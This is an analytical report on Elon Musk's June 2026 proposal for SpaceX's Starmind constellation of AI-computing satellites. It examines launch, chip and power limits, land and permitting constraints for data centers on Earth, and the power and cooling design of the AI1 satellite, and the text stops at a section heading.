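# Elon Musk's case for terawatt-scale AI computing in orbit

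## What Musk claimed in June 2026 and what SpaceX plans to build

An orbital data center is one or more satellites that carry AI chips, run them on sunlight and send the results to Earth. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, plans a constellation of up to one million such satellites called Starmind. On June 8, 2026, four days before SpaceX's shares began trading, Musk presented the first design, AI1, and argued that computing in orbit should eventually grow by a terawatt a year. A terawatt is a trillion watts, about twice the average electricity use of the United States.

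Engineers measure a data center's size by its electric power, because power limits how many chips it can run. The basic unit is the rack, a cabinet of tightly linked AI chips. Nvidia's GB300 rack holds 72 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) and draws about 120 to 140 kilowatts, roughly as much as a hundred American homes. A gigawatt (a billion watts) can power about 8,000 of these racks. On its first earnings call as a public company, SpaceX (2026) said it had 1.4 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of June, all of it on the ground.

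These machines train AI models and run them. In training, thousands of chips use huge quantities of data to adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, and the chips must keep exchanging results. Running the finished model to answer requests is called inference, and a single rack can often handle a request alone. Inference is therefore much easier than training to do on satellites that fly kilometers apart.

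Low Earth orbit is the region up to about 2,000 kilometers above the ground, where a satellite circles the planet in roughly an hour and a half to two hours. SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites fly there. AI1 would too, in a sun-synchronous orbit, a near-polar path that keeps a fixed angle to the Sun. In the dawn-dusk version, the satellite follows the line between day and night and stays in sunlight almost all the time.

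### The satellite and the factory

Musk appeared in the 30-minute video on X with Ian Dahl, an engineer on the Starlink team, and Dan Huot, who asked the questions. Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk Shows Detailed Design of AI Data Center Satellite* (2026) described the satellite project as the driving force behind the share sale. The audience included people deciding that week whether to buy shares, which is a reason to treat everything in the video with care.

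The most widely repeated line, "No big deal", comes from the headline of The Decoder's *SpaceX wants to put data centers in orbit* (2026), not from Musk. Reuters' *Ahead of SpaceX IPO, Musk says AI satellites will use mostly existing* (2026) quotes him as telling viewers that SpaceX did not consider this "a super hard problem compared to the things we already do", and that there was "not some magic that is necessary, that doesn't exist". Both remarks concerned the satellite, and SpaceX had already developed much of its technology for the Starlink V3 model. Musk described the other two parts of the plan, the rocket and the chips, as difficult. In the transcript that The Singju Post (2026) published, he said of flying Starship again without refurbishment, "This is incredibly difficult", and added that the world could expand chipmaking to a terawatt a year only "with a lot of difficulty".

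Musk called the AI1 satellite shown on screen a draft of version 1. Its computing payload draws 150 kilowatts at peak and 120 kilowatts on average, which makes it roughly equivalent to one GB300 rack. *Starmind*, SpaceX's page on the project, lists a wingspan of 70 meters, a deployed height of 20 meters and an efficiency of 70 kilowatts per ton. At that ratio, the satellite weighs about 2.1 tons if SpaceX counts peak power, or 1.7 tons if it counts average power.

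Nearly all of AI1's structure is for collecting energy and shedding it as heat. Musk assumed the solar array would produce 250 watts per square meter, so 150 kilowatts takes 600 square meters of panel. The radiators, which shed heat by emitting infrared light, face edge-on to the Sun and radiate from both sides. At Musk's 1,400 watts per square meter, they need about 107 square meters. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft* gives a consistent figure of up to 110 square meters. Musk said, "Everything else is pretty small by comparison." He and Dahl consider AI1 simpler than a Starlink satellite, though bigger, because it would not have Starlink's large antennas.

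Laser links with a capacity of about a terabit per second would connect the satellites to one another and to Starlink, which would send the results to the ground. Musk put the altitude at 600 to 800 kilometers and the delay at about three milliseconds. That delay is right for a satellite directly overhead, since light travels 300 kilometers in a millisecond. A route through several Starlink satellites would take longer, but the extra delay would hardly matter to someone using a chatbot.

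SpaceX wants to build these satellites in a new plant, Gigasat, on a 1,000-acre site in Bastrop, Texas. The plant would cover 11 million square feet, about one square kilometer, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX unveils 11-million-square-foot Gigasat factory* (2026). The company plans to make its own silicon solar ingots, wafers and cells there, as well as circuit boards and the finished satellites. In June, SpaceX was building the solar factory but not yet the satellite hall. Musk expected both to operate "at some reasonable volume by the end of next year" (2027).

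### Three limits and a chain of premises

Musk named three things that the plan needs in quantity: mass to orbit, solar power with radiators to match, and chips.

SpaceX's Falcon rockets carry about 2,500 tons to orbit a year, more than 80 percent of the world's total by Musk's count. In June Musk thought a million tons a year, 400 times as much, was possible "in about 3 years". By August the goal was "well over 1 million tons" a year, and probably ten million eventually. These increases depend on Starship, the company's large new rocket, and on SpaceX recovering and reflying both of its stages, which it had not yet done when Musk spoke.

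Musk argued that a satellite needs no power plant and that "cooling is actually much easier in space than it is on Earth", because a radiator can face the vacuum. SpaceX claims more narrowly on its project page that its satellites cut the energy spent on cooling by a factor of ten because they need no chillers, cooling towers or fans. That claim does not address how much radiator the company must build and launch to get that saving.

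Existing chips are enough to begin with. Musk expected the whole industry to reach about 100 gigawatts of new AI chips a year. To get from there to a terawatt a year, he proposed Terafab, an enormous chip factory that SpaceX plans with Tesla. A terawatt a year would require a billion chips, each drawing a kilowatt and as large as today's printing machines can make, plus their memory.

These three limits are all matters of supply. The full argument has more links, several of which went unspoken on June 8:

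1. Buyers will want far more AI computing than exists today, in the end a terawatt of new capacity every year. Musk gave no forecast to support this: "I think there will be an appetite for that, but we'll see."
2. Earth cannot provide the electricity in time, because power plants, grid connections and sites take too long to add.
3. A satellite can collect the power for a rack of chips and shed the heat, using hardware close to what SpaceX already flies.
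4. Starship will lift millions of tons a year at a small fraction of today's price.
5. Manufacturers can make enough chips, and the chips will last long enough in orbit to repay their cost.
6. Racks on separate satellites, joined by lasers, can do a large share of the work that AI companies need.
7. The result is cheaper than the same computing on the ground, or so much quicker to obtain that customers will pay extra.
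8. Regulators, astronomers and other satellite operators can live with the traffic, and the atmosphere can absorb the launches and the burning up of old satellites.

The effect of a failed assumption depends partly on the program's scale. Chip supply would hardly constrain a program of one gigawatt a year, which would take about one percent of the output Musk foresees for the industry. At a hundred gigawatts a year, SpaceX would need all of it. If satellites work well for inference but not for training, the plan could still go ahead at a smaller scale. High launch costs would hurt it at any scale. A power shortage on Earth favors orbit only if companies can get computing capacity there sooner. For example, a five-year wait for a rocket would not help a company that could get a grid connection in three.

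### The timetable, and the caution in the share-sale filing

Musk said SpaceX would try to reach an annualized rate of one gigawatt a year by the end of 2027, and would then "aspirationally" multiply the rate by ten each year. He called these dates "just our best guess" and "not a promise of what we'll do". He gave no date for reaching a terawatt, which he said depended on progress in chipmaking.

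Dividing each target by AI1's average of 120 kilowatts gives the number of satellites behind it:

| Musk's target date | Computing power launched | AI1 satellites per year | AI1 satellites per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | 1 gigawatt a year | 8,300 | 23 |
| End of 2028 | 10 gigawatts a year | 83,000 | 230 |
| End of 2029 | 100 gigawatts a year | 830,000 | 2,300 |
| None given | 1,000 gigawatts a year | 8.3 million | 23,000 |

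Tom's Hardware calculated that the first gigawatt would take "more than 6,000" satellites by dividing one gigawatt by each satellite's peak power. The opening target is steep on either count. SpaceX had about 10,200 working Starlink satellites in orbit at the end of June 2026, after seven years of launches. To meet the target in the first row of the table, it would have to launch four-fifths of that number in a single year, using larger spacecraft.

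The target is an annualized rate, however, so launching about 700 satellites in December 2027 alone would meet it. Those satellites would put less than a tenth of a gigawatt in orbit. Even this is hard to reconcile with SpaceX's project page, where the company expects Gigasat to allow the deployment of thousands of satellites "starting as soon as late 2027". Production would have to start and reach 700 satellites a month in roughly the same season.

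SpaceX was more guarded in its formal statements to investors. Before a company sells shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement that includes a list of risks. SpaceX made its statement public on May 20, 2026, according to Quartr's *Space Exploration Technologies* (2026), but Reuters had seen a draft in April. In the draft, SpaceX described its work on orbital AI computing as "in early stages" and dependent on "unproven technologies", and warned that it might never "achieve commercial viability", according to The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). SpaceX also told investors in the filing that it could not yet secure enough chips, Tom's Hardware reported.

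These warnings are weak evidence that the plan will fail. Securities law requires them, and they protect the company if investors later sue, so lawyers tend to include everything that might go wrong. They do show that in the spring of 2026 SpaceX was unwilling to call the technology proven in a document with legal force, a few weeks before Musk told the public that nothing essential was missing. The two statements can both be true if by "technology" SpaceX meant a working, profitable data center and Musk meant panels, radiators and lasers.

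### A terawatt in orbit and a terawatt a year

Much of the confusion about the plan comes from two quantities with nearly the same name. *Installed capacity* is the computing power running at one moment. *Capacity added per year* is how much SpaceX launches in twelve months. Once a constellation has reached a steady size, the link between them is simple:

installed capacity = capacity added per year × working life of a satellite

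One million AI1 satellites at 120 kilowatts each would have an installed capacity of 120 gigawatts, about a quarter of average American electricity use. Installing a full terawatt would take about 8.3 million satellites.

A terawatt *a year* is a much larger claim. If each AI1 works for five years, launching a terawatt annually would build up to five terawatts in orbit, on some 42 million satellites. That is ten times the average electricity use of the United States. Musk compared a terawatt a year with "twice the current electricity consumption of the United States", but the constellation would match that figure only after the first year, because each year's launches add to the total. After the second year, it would draw four times as much as the country.

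If SpaceX is limited to one million satellites and each lasts five years, it can replace 200,000 a year, or 24 gigawatts of AI1 computing. Musk's target for the end of 2029 is four times that rate, at which SpaceX would launch a million AI1 satellites in about fourteen months. The later targets therefore require either permission for many more satellites or much more powerful ones. Musk expects panels and radiators to improve on AI1's figures. For a million satellites to provide one terawatt of installed capacity, each would have to supply a megawatt to its chips, more than eight times AI1's average. With today's panels, each would need about 5,000 square meters of solar array.

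### The Kardashev scale and the Moon

Musk opened the video with a way of ranking civilizations that the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed in 1964. A Type 1 civilization harnesses the power available on its planet, a Type 2 that of its star, and a Type 3 that of its galaxy. Musk set a goal of harnessing one millionth of the Sun's output, a "microsol". To reach a thousand terawatts a year, SpaceX would make solar panels and radiators on the Moon, where gravity is a sixth of Earth's and there is no air, and launch finished satellites from an electromagnetic track instead of on a rocket.

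The Kardashev argument is only loosely connected to the plan for the coming decade. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a microsol is 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts. Reaching it would take 380 million years at a terawatt a year, or 380,000 years at the lunar rate, even if no satellite ever wore out. Musk is right that nobody could collect a microsol on Earth, since it is some two thousand times all the sunlight that falls on the planet. But a terawatt is less than a hundred-thousandth of that sunlight, so the argument is a reason to leave Earth eventually, not a reason to put the first terawatt in orbit. The case for doing that depends on the more ordinary claim that power on the ground is slow and difficult to add.

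### From the first proposals to December 2026

Musk came to the idea after others. The start-up Starcloud argued for training AI in orbit in a 2024 white paper, and Google and Jeff Bezos's Blue Origin have their own programs. Musk began promoting the idea on X in late 2025. In January 2026 SpaceX applied to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses satellites in the US, for a constellation of up to a million satellites. The same month, at Davos, Musk called AI in space a "no-brainer" that was two to three years away, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX's IPO filing says its orbital data centres may never work*.

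SpaceX then bought xAI, Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) dates the merger to February 2. The merger gave SpaceX large data centers on the ground and its own customer for computing in orbit. When Musk announced it, he gave the calculation behind the plan: launching a million tons of satellites a year, at 100 kilowatts per ton, would add 100 gigawatts of computing annually. At AI1's 70 kilowatts per ton, the same million tons would add only 70 gigawatts.

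The shares began trading on June 12, and the sale raised about $85.7 billion after costs. *Another 'Star' is born* (Wall, 2026) reported on June 25 that the constellation had since been named. On August 4, Musk was more specific about the satellite's computer than he had been in June, describing it as an optimized version of Nvidia's newer 72-chip system, Vera Rubin NVL72. SpaceX plans to install the same computer in its buildings on Earth because Musk expects it to be simpler and cheaper than the standard rack.

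By early December 2026, SpaceX had not yet launched its first AI satellite. The FCC granted SpaceX an American license for up to one million of them on November 25, according to Newsweek's *FCC Approves 1 Million SpaceX Satellites as China AI Race Heats Up* (2026). The company's Starship rocket put working satellites into orbit for the first time on September 28, and in mid-November the launch tower caught a returning upper stage, according to *Is Starmind Realistic?* (2026), Kennedy's running account on the enthusiast site Optimusk.

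Reports differ on whether the first prototypes will fly early or late in 2027, and SpaceX has not said which. In August, Musk told analysts only that launches would start "next year" and gave no launch rate. The company's finance chief, Bret Johnsen, repeated the 2027 target at a Goldman Sachs conference on September 10, as Griessel (2026) reported in *SpaceX Just Revealed That Orbital Data Centers Will Be Here Sooner*. This is SpaceX's latest dated statement on timing. Everything the company has announced is consistent with a few test satellites during 2027 and volume production starting at the end of that year.

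Meanwhile, SpaceX is putting its money into computing on Earth. In the second quarter it spent about $15.8 billion on AI computing infrastructure, out of $18.4 billion in total capital spending. Third-quarter capital spending rose to $19.6 billion, and the AI division, which leases capacity to Anthropic and Google among others, took in $7.56 billion, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. Musk expects the company's computing capacity to grow from just over 2 gigawatts at the end of 2026 to closer to 10 gigawatts than 5 by the end of 2027. So even if the June timetable holds, SpaceX will add several gigawatts on Earth during 2027 and probably well under one in orbit.

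## Power, land and permits for data centers on Earth

Musk wants to put data centers in orbit because electricity supply is slow to expand on Earth. He made this argument most fully in February 2026, four months before he presented AI1, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Stripe co-founder John Collison. In the transcript, which Patel published as *Elon Musk*, the first question was why anyone would put chips in orbit when energy is only 10 to 15 percent of a data center's cost. Musk answered, "The availability of energy is the issue." He said chip output was growing exponentially while electricity output outside China was nearly flat, so companies would soon have chips they could not turn on. He expected large clusters to start facing this problem toward the end of 2026.

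The argument is therefore about time to power, which is how long a company waits for firm, connected electricity at a site. A long enough wait on Earth could make orbit the better choice even if computing there cost more.

### How fast demand is growing

In 2024 Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers had used 176 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2023, an average load of 20 gigawatts, and would use between 325 and 580 TWh in 2028. On that projection, their average load would grow by 3.4 to 9.2 gigawatts a year from 2023 to 2028.

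More recent figures suggest that this range is too low. Texas grid officials expect developers to build about 65 gigawatts of data centers in their territory by 2032, or roughly 11 gigawatts a year, according to *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans* (Webb, 2026). Data centers seldom draw all the power they are connected for, but even at 70 percent, the Texas additions would average about 7.5 gigawatts a year, near the top of the laboratory's range for the whole country.

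The claim that electricity output is flat outside China was true of the United States for a long time. Annual generation stayed a little above 4,000 TWh from the mid-2000s to the early 2020s. But demand was flat too, so utilities had little reason to build. When demand was rising in the 1950s and 1960s, American output roughly doubled every decade. The long plateau is therefore weak evidence about how fast the industry can expand for customers who will pay almost anything for speed.

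A country that wants to expand its power supply can do so quickly, as China has. Between 2015 and 2024, China's annual generation grew by about 4,200 TWh, as much as the United States produces in total. That added more than 50 gigawatts of average output each year, which is several times what American data centers are likely to need in the next few years but only about a twentieth of a terawatt. Musk's premise therefore looks much stronger at the scale he eventually wants than at the scale anyone is now planning for.

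### From a request to a running site

A developer first obtains land, zoning approval and environmental permits, and asks the local utility for a connection. The utility then studies whether its lines and power plants can handle the new load. Musk complained, "They have to do a study for a year." If the network is too weak, someone must build transmission lines and a substation, and order transformers to step the voltage down. The grid must also have enough generating capacity.

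Developers have asked the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, to connect 474 gigawatts of projects, more than five times the grid's record demand. Much of this is speculative, because a place in the queue is cheap compared with the value of getting power early, and developers can apply at several sites for one data center. ERCOT now plans to process applications in groups. Up to 200 gigawatts could qualify for the first group, Batch Zero, including the 65 gigawatts that officials consider most likely to be built. ERCOT had planned to tell developers in Batch Zero in the spring of 2027 how much power each would get.

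Developers also have to wait for equipment. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put average delivery times in 2025 at 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for the ones that connect a power plant to the grid. A developer who orders only after the utility has finished its study could easily wait more than three years in all. Large companies shorten the wait by reserving equipment before they have a site.

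Musk said gas turbines were "sold out through 2030". He attributed the shortage to the blades and vanes inside them, which he said only three companies cast, and said a buyer could get everything else 12 to 18 months sooner. Manufacturers' order books broadly support him. GE Vernova, one of the three main makers of large turbines, told investors in December 2025 that it expected to end the year with 80 gigawatts of orders and reservations. It planned to be producing 20 gigawatts a year by the middle of 2026, so the backlog was about four years of output at that rate. However, a data center can also run on many small turbines instead of large ones.

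A lack of public permission can also stop a project that has met the other requirements. On August 3, 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott told ERCOT and the state's utility regulator to approve no more data center connections until they had audited the applicants' water use, tax breaks, cooling technology and ownership. A year earlier, he had courted the same companies and called Texas the "epicenter" of AI development. BloombergNEF, an energy research firm, estimated that the audit could delay 49.8 gigawatts of load and cost developers up to $15 billion (Sonal Patel, 2026, *Texas Audit Could Delay 49.8 GW of Data Center Load*).

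Governor Abbott's pause could delay about 300 large data centers, but it didn't cover many other projects (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). ERCOT expected to finish the audit by December (DCD, *Abbott halts new Texas data center permits pending ERCOT audit*). By November 18, the state's environmental regulators were reviewing data center permits again (Rains, *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*, 2026). A few months' delay is a small part of a three-year wait. Developers may be hurt more by no longer being able to count on Texas to keep its rules the same.

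### Local opposition

New York went further than Texas. On July 14 Governor Kathy Hochul suspended state environmental permits for a year for data centers that can draw 50 megawatts or more, the first statewide moratorium in the country, according to the law firm Linklaters. In May, nearly 12 gigawatts of data center requests were waiting in the state's connection queue, including more than 8 gigawatts added in 2025. In September the board of Loudoun County, Virginia, home to the world's densest cluster of data centers, voted to pause new applications, DCD reported.

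Several groups count the projects that opponents stop, and their totals differ widely. Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* lists at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed between January and March. The group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion in the second quarter, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Delayed projects may still go ahead, so these totals overstate what developers have permanently lost.

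The climate company Relae found that community opposition stopped 16 American data center projects in the third quarter, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson, 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Relae valued the projects at $64 billion. Local governments formally denied seven and blocked four through zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). Heatmap's *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) puts the same quarter at about $130 billion, twice Relae's figure. The two groups probably differ over which cancellations to blame on opposition and how to value them. Heatmap considers its total an undercount because only about 60 percent of projects disclose their planned investment.

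The losses are substantial by either count. Heatmap found that about half the projects that met a local backlash in 2026 were cancelled, and that roughly $1 trillion of planned investment now faces sustained or meaningful opposition. The biggest technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI that year. Cancelling a project does not always reduce total capacity, because the developer can install the same chips in another county. But sites are getting harder to find. Data Center Watch noted in its *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) that towns and states are increasingly adopting restrictions before anyone has proposed a project there.

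Local opposition to data centers is better evidence for Musk's premise than the turbine shortage. Manufacturers respond to high prices by expanding their factories, as GE Vernova is doing, and this can ease the shortage. But opposition tends to grow with construction, since every new site has neighbors. Satellites have no nearby residents to object, though SpaceX must satisfy space regulators instead of a county board.

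### How much land a terawatt needs

In February, Patel asked Musk what data centers on Earth would run out of, since the solar panels needed to power a terawatt of them would cover 1 percent of the land area of the United States. That much computing would require about four terawatts of panels, because panels on the ground produce around a quarter of their rated output on average.

His sum is right. A solar farm has gaps between its rows, so it holds about 40 watts of panel capacity per square meter of site. At a quarter of that capacity, the average output is 10 watts per square meter. The area follows by division:

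| Average solar output | Site area | Share of US land |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigawatt | 100 square kilometers | 0.001% |
| 100 gigawatts | 10,000 square kilometers | 0.1% |
| 1 terawatt | 100,000 square kilometers | 1.1% |
| 5 terawatts | 500,000 square kilometers | 5.5% |
| 1,000 terawatts | 100 million square kilometers | 11 times the total |

One terawatt would take about a third of Nevada, somewhat less land than American farmers use to grow corn for ethanol. Cooling and battery losses would add perhaps a quarter or a third to that area, which does not change the conclusion.

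The five-terawatt row is the fairer comparison with Musk's final target, because launching a terawatt a year would eventually put about five terawatts in orbit. Solar farms for that much computing would cover an area larger than California. Building them is physically possible, but American voters seem very unlikely to agree to it.

In June Musk made a shorter and weaker version of the argument in a video transcribed in *Elon Musk's Full SpaceX Update From Today* (2026). He said that Earth is 70 percent water and that much of the rest is Antarctica, Siberia or northern Canada, so the usable area for solar power is "quite small". The power that area could supply is small compared with the Sun's output, which he was discussing at that point, but large compared with a terawatt. Even if only a tenth of Earth's roughly 149 million square kilometers of land were suitable for solar farms, they could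 produce about 150 terawatts, some forty times the world's present electricity use. Land does become a decisive limit at the thousand terawatts Musk wants to launch each year from the Moon, because matching the first year alone would take two-thirds of all the land on Earth.

When Patel asked whether SpaceX would go to space only after covering Nevada in panels, Musk replied, "Try getting the permits for that." In October 2025 the federal government had cancelled its joint environmental review of Esmeralda 7, a group of Nevada solar projects with a planned capacity of 6.2 gigawatts, though the developers could still apply separately. Collison pointed out that Texas and Nevada also have private land, enough at least for "the next Colossus and the next one after that". Musk replied that his companies were already expanding solar production, but could do so only at a certain rate. He had said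 shortly before that scaling solar on Earth was "a good way to go", though finding land, getting permits and adding batteries would take time.

### Ways around the grid

A company that does not want to wait for a utility can build its own power supply, as xAI, now part of SpaceX, did in Memphis. xAI says it built its first large data center there, Colossus, in 122 days in 2024. Part of the power came from gas turbines that ran for about a year before the county granted an air permit. xAI argued that it did not need a permit for temporary turbines.

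xAI's second site, Colossus 2, was harder. Musk told Patel and Collison that the team had to "gang together a whole bunch of turbines". After permit trouble in Tennessee, xAI built the power plant a few miles away in Mississippi and ran high-voltage lines back across the border. He said getting a gigawatt online took a series of "miracles". This supports his point about the difficulty of powering data centers on Earth, but also shows that a determined company could get around both the grid queue and an unfriendly regulator without leaving the Memphis area.

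Musk also explained why a gigawatt on the ground runs fewer chips than people expect. He estimated that 330,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips need about a gigawatt of generating capacity. At 72 chips to a rack, that is about 4,600 racks, which draw about 550 megawatts on average. The rest covers networking, storage, cooling in the hottest hour of the year (up to 40 percent extra) and spare generators for when others are being serviced (another 20 to 25 percent). SpaceX rates its AI1 satellites by the power that reaches their chips, so by Musk's reckoning a gigawatt of them would replace about 1.8 gigawatts of generators in Memphis, although many of the generators would be idle most of the time.

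Solar panels with batteries avoid the turbine queue. Running a one-gigawatt data center through a 15-hour night takes 15 gigawatt-hours of storage, about a third of what Tesla, a leading supplier, installed worldwide in 2025. Cloudy weeks would require either far more storage or a gas backup. *Fast, scalable, clean, and cheap enough* (2024), which Baranko and colleagues wrote with researchers from Collison's company, estimates that a developer could build such a site, with gas generators for bad weather, in about two years. It also identifies enough suitable land in the American Southwest for more than a terawatt of data centers. No company has yet run a frontier-scale data center mainly on off-grid solar power, so the two-year estimate is untested at that size.

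Musk blamed tariffs of "several hundred percent" for keeping Colossus off solar power. In 2025 the United States set duties on solar cells and panels from four Southeast Asian countries that ranged from about 15 percent to more than 3,500 percent, so his figure was accurate for only some suppliers. A government can also reverse tariffs. SpaceX and Tesla are both working toward making 100 gigawatts of solar cells a year. A year's output would supply an average of 25 gigawatts on the ground. Musk would rather send the cells to orbit, where he expects each one to produce about five times as much power.

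The existing grid has some spare capacity. Musk noted that American power plants can produce more than 1,000 gigawatts while average use is about 500, and concluded that Tesla's cars and robots could charge at night using the difference. He overstated the spare capacity, because record demand reached about 760 gigawatts in July 2025 and plants sometimes have to shut down for repairs. Still, the grid can also supply data centers that are able to cut their use for a few hours when demand peaks. In *Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), Norris and colleagues at Duke University estimated that the existing system could serve 76 gigawatts of new load if those customers gave up 0.25 percent of their annual electricity use at such times. Batteries or backup generators could keep the chips running during those cuts. This is probably the quickest source of power on the list, though a developer still needs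 a local line with spare capacity and a utility willing to supply power on these terms.

Nuclear power will contribute little before 2030. The last two reactors that an American utility built from scratch, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, entered service in 2023 and 2024, about seven years late. Restarting a closed reactor is quicker, but only a few can be restarted.

Companies can also build abroad. Musk exempted China from his claim that electricity output is flat, but American export controls keep the best chips out of China. The Gulf states have gas, sunlight and governments that can approve projects quickly. In 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually draw five gigawatts. American companies need export licenses to send advanced chips there, and some customers will not want their models hosted in another country.

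### SpaceX's own plans on the ground

SpaceX's own behavior is the best test of the premise. On the October 20 earnings call, Musk said the company could add about 10 gigawatts on land during 2027 (EconoTimes, *Musk Says SpaceX Could Add About 10 Gigawatts of Ground AI Capacity*, 2026). Two weeks later, *Elon Is Doing It Again* (Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2026) reported that the company had raised its 2027 estimate to about 13 gigawatts, and compared this to all the data center capacity Google had built since 1999.

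Analysts at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data center construction, consider the target possible. Fourteen months before the deadline, they had identified more than 9 gigawatts of capacity, including 3.6 gigawatts under construction. Well over half of the target was not yet being built. SpaceX needs the same approvals as everyone else. Its proposal for a $24 billion gas-powered data center in Starbase, its company town in Texas, goes up for approval in December, just before the state changes governors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a s $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer*.

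Even if SpaceX fell far short and added only 5 gigawatts, one company would still have added more in a year than the low end of the Berkeley projection for the entire country. That is hard to reconcile with Musk's unqualified prediction to Patel in February that nobody would be able to scale AI computing on the ground.

A more charitable reading is that SpaceX is taking the gigawatts that are still easy to get. Few rivals have its combination of cash, turbine experience and willingness to fight over permits. But each new plant leaves fewer turbines and less public tolerance for the next. Musk thinks SpaceX and Tesla will probably have to cast their own turbine blades to keep adding power. If they succeed, that will remove one of his main reasons for going to orbit.

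Under Musk's June timetable, SpaceX would not be launching 10 gigawatts a year until the end of 2028, but it plans at least 10 gigawatts on the ground in 2027 alone. A customer who wants a gigawatt in 2028 will almost certainly get it sooner on Earth, even after a three-year wait that began in 2025. For orbit to offer something the ground cannot, SpaceX would have to launch something like the 100 gigawatts a year that Musk hopes to reach by the end of 2029. A hundred gigawatts is about twice the average output that China, the world's fastest builder of new power supply, has been adding each year for all purposes.

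## Generating power and shedding heat on one satellite

An AI satellite generates its own power, so it needs no grid connection, but it also has to carry its own cooling system. About 817 kilowatts of sunlight fall on AI1's 600 square meters of solar panel. The panels convert 150 kilowatts to electricity and reflect a little of the rest. They absorb the remainder as heat, which doesn't reach the computer. This warms the panels to roughly 45 °C, at which point they radiate heat from front and back as fast as they absorb it.

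The electricity passes through converters to the chips, and smaller amounts go to the pumps, thrusters and laser links. Chips do not store energy, so almost all the power they draw turns into heat. A liquid coolant collects this heat from metal plates pressed against the chips and carries it to the radiators.

### Sunlight in a dawn-dusk orbit

Above the atmosphere, sunlight delivers about 1,361 watts to each square meter facing the Sun. A satellite in an ordinary low orbit misses much of this because it passes through Earth's shadow on every orbit. *To Boldly Go* (Nishball, Myana and Holbrook, 2026) estimates that such satellites are in sunlight about 60 percent of the time, which cuts the average to about 800 watts per square meter. Their batteries would have to run all the chips for more than half an hour at a time, about 15 times a day.

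AI1's orbit avoids most of these eclipses. Earth is slightly wider at the equator, and the pull of this bulge slowly turns the plane of a tilted orbit. The plane of an orbit 600 to 800 kilometers high and tilted about 98 degrees to the equator turns once a year, keeping pace with Earth's path around the Sun. In the dawn-dusk version of this orbit, the Sun therefore stays to one side of the orbital plane all year.

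The alignment is imperfect because Earth's own axis is tilted. At 600 kilometers, the satellite still passes through the shadow on every orbit for about three months a year, around one of the solstices. Turyshev (2026), in *Orbital Data Centers*, a sizing study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), gives the usual formula for the length of an eclipse:

cos φ = √(1 − (R/r)²) ÷ cos β

Here R is Earth's radius, r is the radius of the orbit, and β is the angle between the orbital plane and the direction of the Sun. The eclipse lasts φ/180 of each orbit, with φ in degrees. In the worst week, β falls to about 59 degrees and the satellite spends 21 minutes of each 97-minute orbit in the dark. That adds up to about five hours a day, more than the 35 minutes a day that Nishball and colleagues allow. Over a year, though, the satellite is in sunlight about 96 percent of the time.

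Running the chips at 120 kilowatts for 21 minutes takes 42 kilowatt-hours, about as much as a small electric car's battery holds. Batteries wear out faster if they discharge fully, and they lose capacity with age. With Turyshev's allowances for both, AI1 would need about 66 kilowatt-hours of battery, weighing 250 to 440 kilograms on a satellite of about two tons. SpaceX could instead pause the chips during eclipses and lose about 4 percent of a year's computing. Pausing looks like the better choice, since other satellites could take over the work.

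AI1 may have to slow its chips in those weeks, even with a large battery. By Turyshev's energy balance, running 120 kilowatts of chips through the longest eclipses takes 156 kilowatts of solar panels, because the panels must recharge the battery while powering the chips. AI1's array produces 150 kilowatts, and the pumps and thrusters need some of that.

### The solar array and how it ages

At Musk's 250 watts per square meter, the panels would convert about 18 percent of the sunlight that reaches them. The array on SpaceX's Starlink V3 satellites produces 50.4 kilowatts from 257 square meters, or 196 watts per square meter, according to *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), a feasibility study from Forethought, a research group that works on the effects of advanced AI. AI1's panels therefore have to produce about a quarter more power per square meter than Starlink V3's.

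Forethought assumes that the V3 cells convert 20 percent of sunlight into electricity and that gaps between cells, wiring and heat reduce that output by 28 percent. With the same losses, AI1 would need cells that are about 25.5 percent efficient, close to the efficiency of the best silicon panels on sale. If SpaceX packed the cells more tightly and cut the losses to 17 percent, it would need an efficiency of about 22 percent. Either change is a modest step for a company that plans to make its own cells.

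Other estimates assume panels that produce more power. Turyshev assumes 300 watts per square meter, and van Berkel (2026), in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute*, assumes 400. Van Berkel's figure requires cells that are about 30 percent efficient, and only the multilayer cells used on traditional spacecraft reach that level. Forethought estimates that these cost $50 to $100 per watt, compared with 20 to 50 cents for ordinary silicon. Multilayer cells for a single AI1 would therefore cost at least $7.5 million.

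Radiation in orbit damages silicon cells faster than it damages multilayer cells. Multilayer cells on the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3 lost about 0.18 percent of their power a year. Forethought assumes that silicon loses 8 percent a year, which leaves 66 percent after five years. An AI1 array that produced 150 kilowatts when new would then produce 99. SpaceX would need an array of about 910 square meters to still get 150 kilowatts after five years.

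Forethought based its rate partly on CubeSats, very small satellites whose cells had little protective glass, so the rate may be too high for AI1. Turyshev assumes a loss of 15 percent over the whole mission, which would leave AI1 with about 128 kilowatts, enough for its average load but little more. Forethought also expects the chips to fail at about the same pace as the panels lose output. The surviving chips would then need less power, so SpaceX could use a smaller array.

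### How much more a panel produces in orbit

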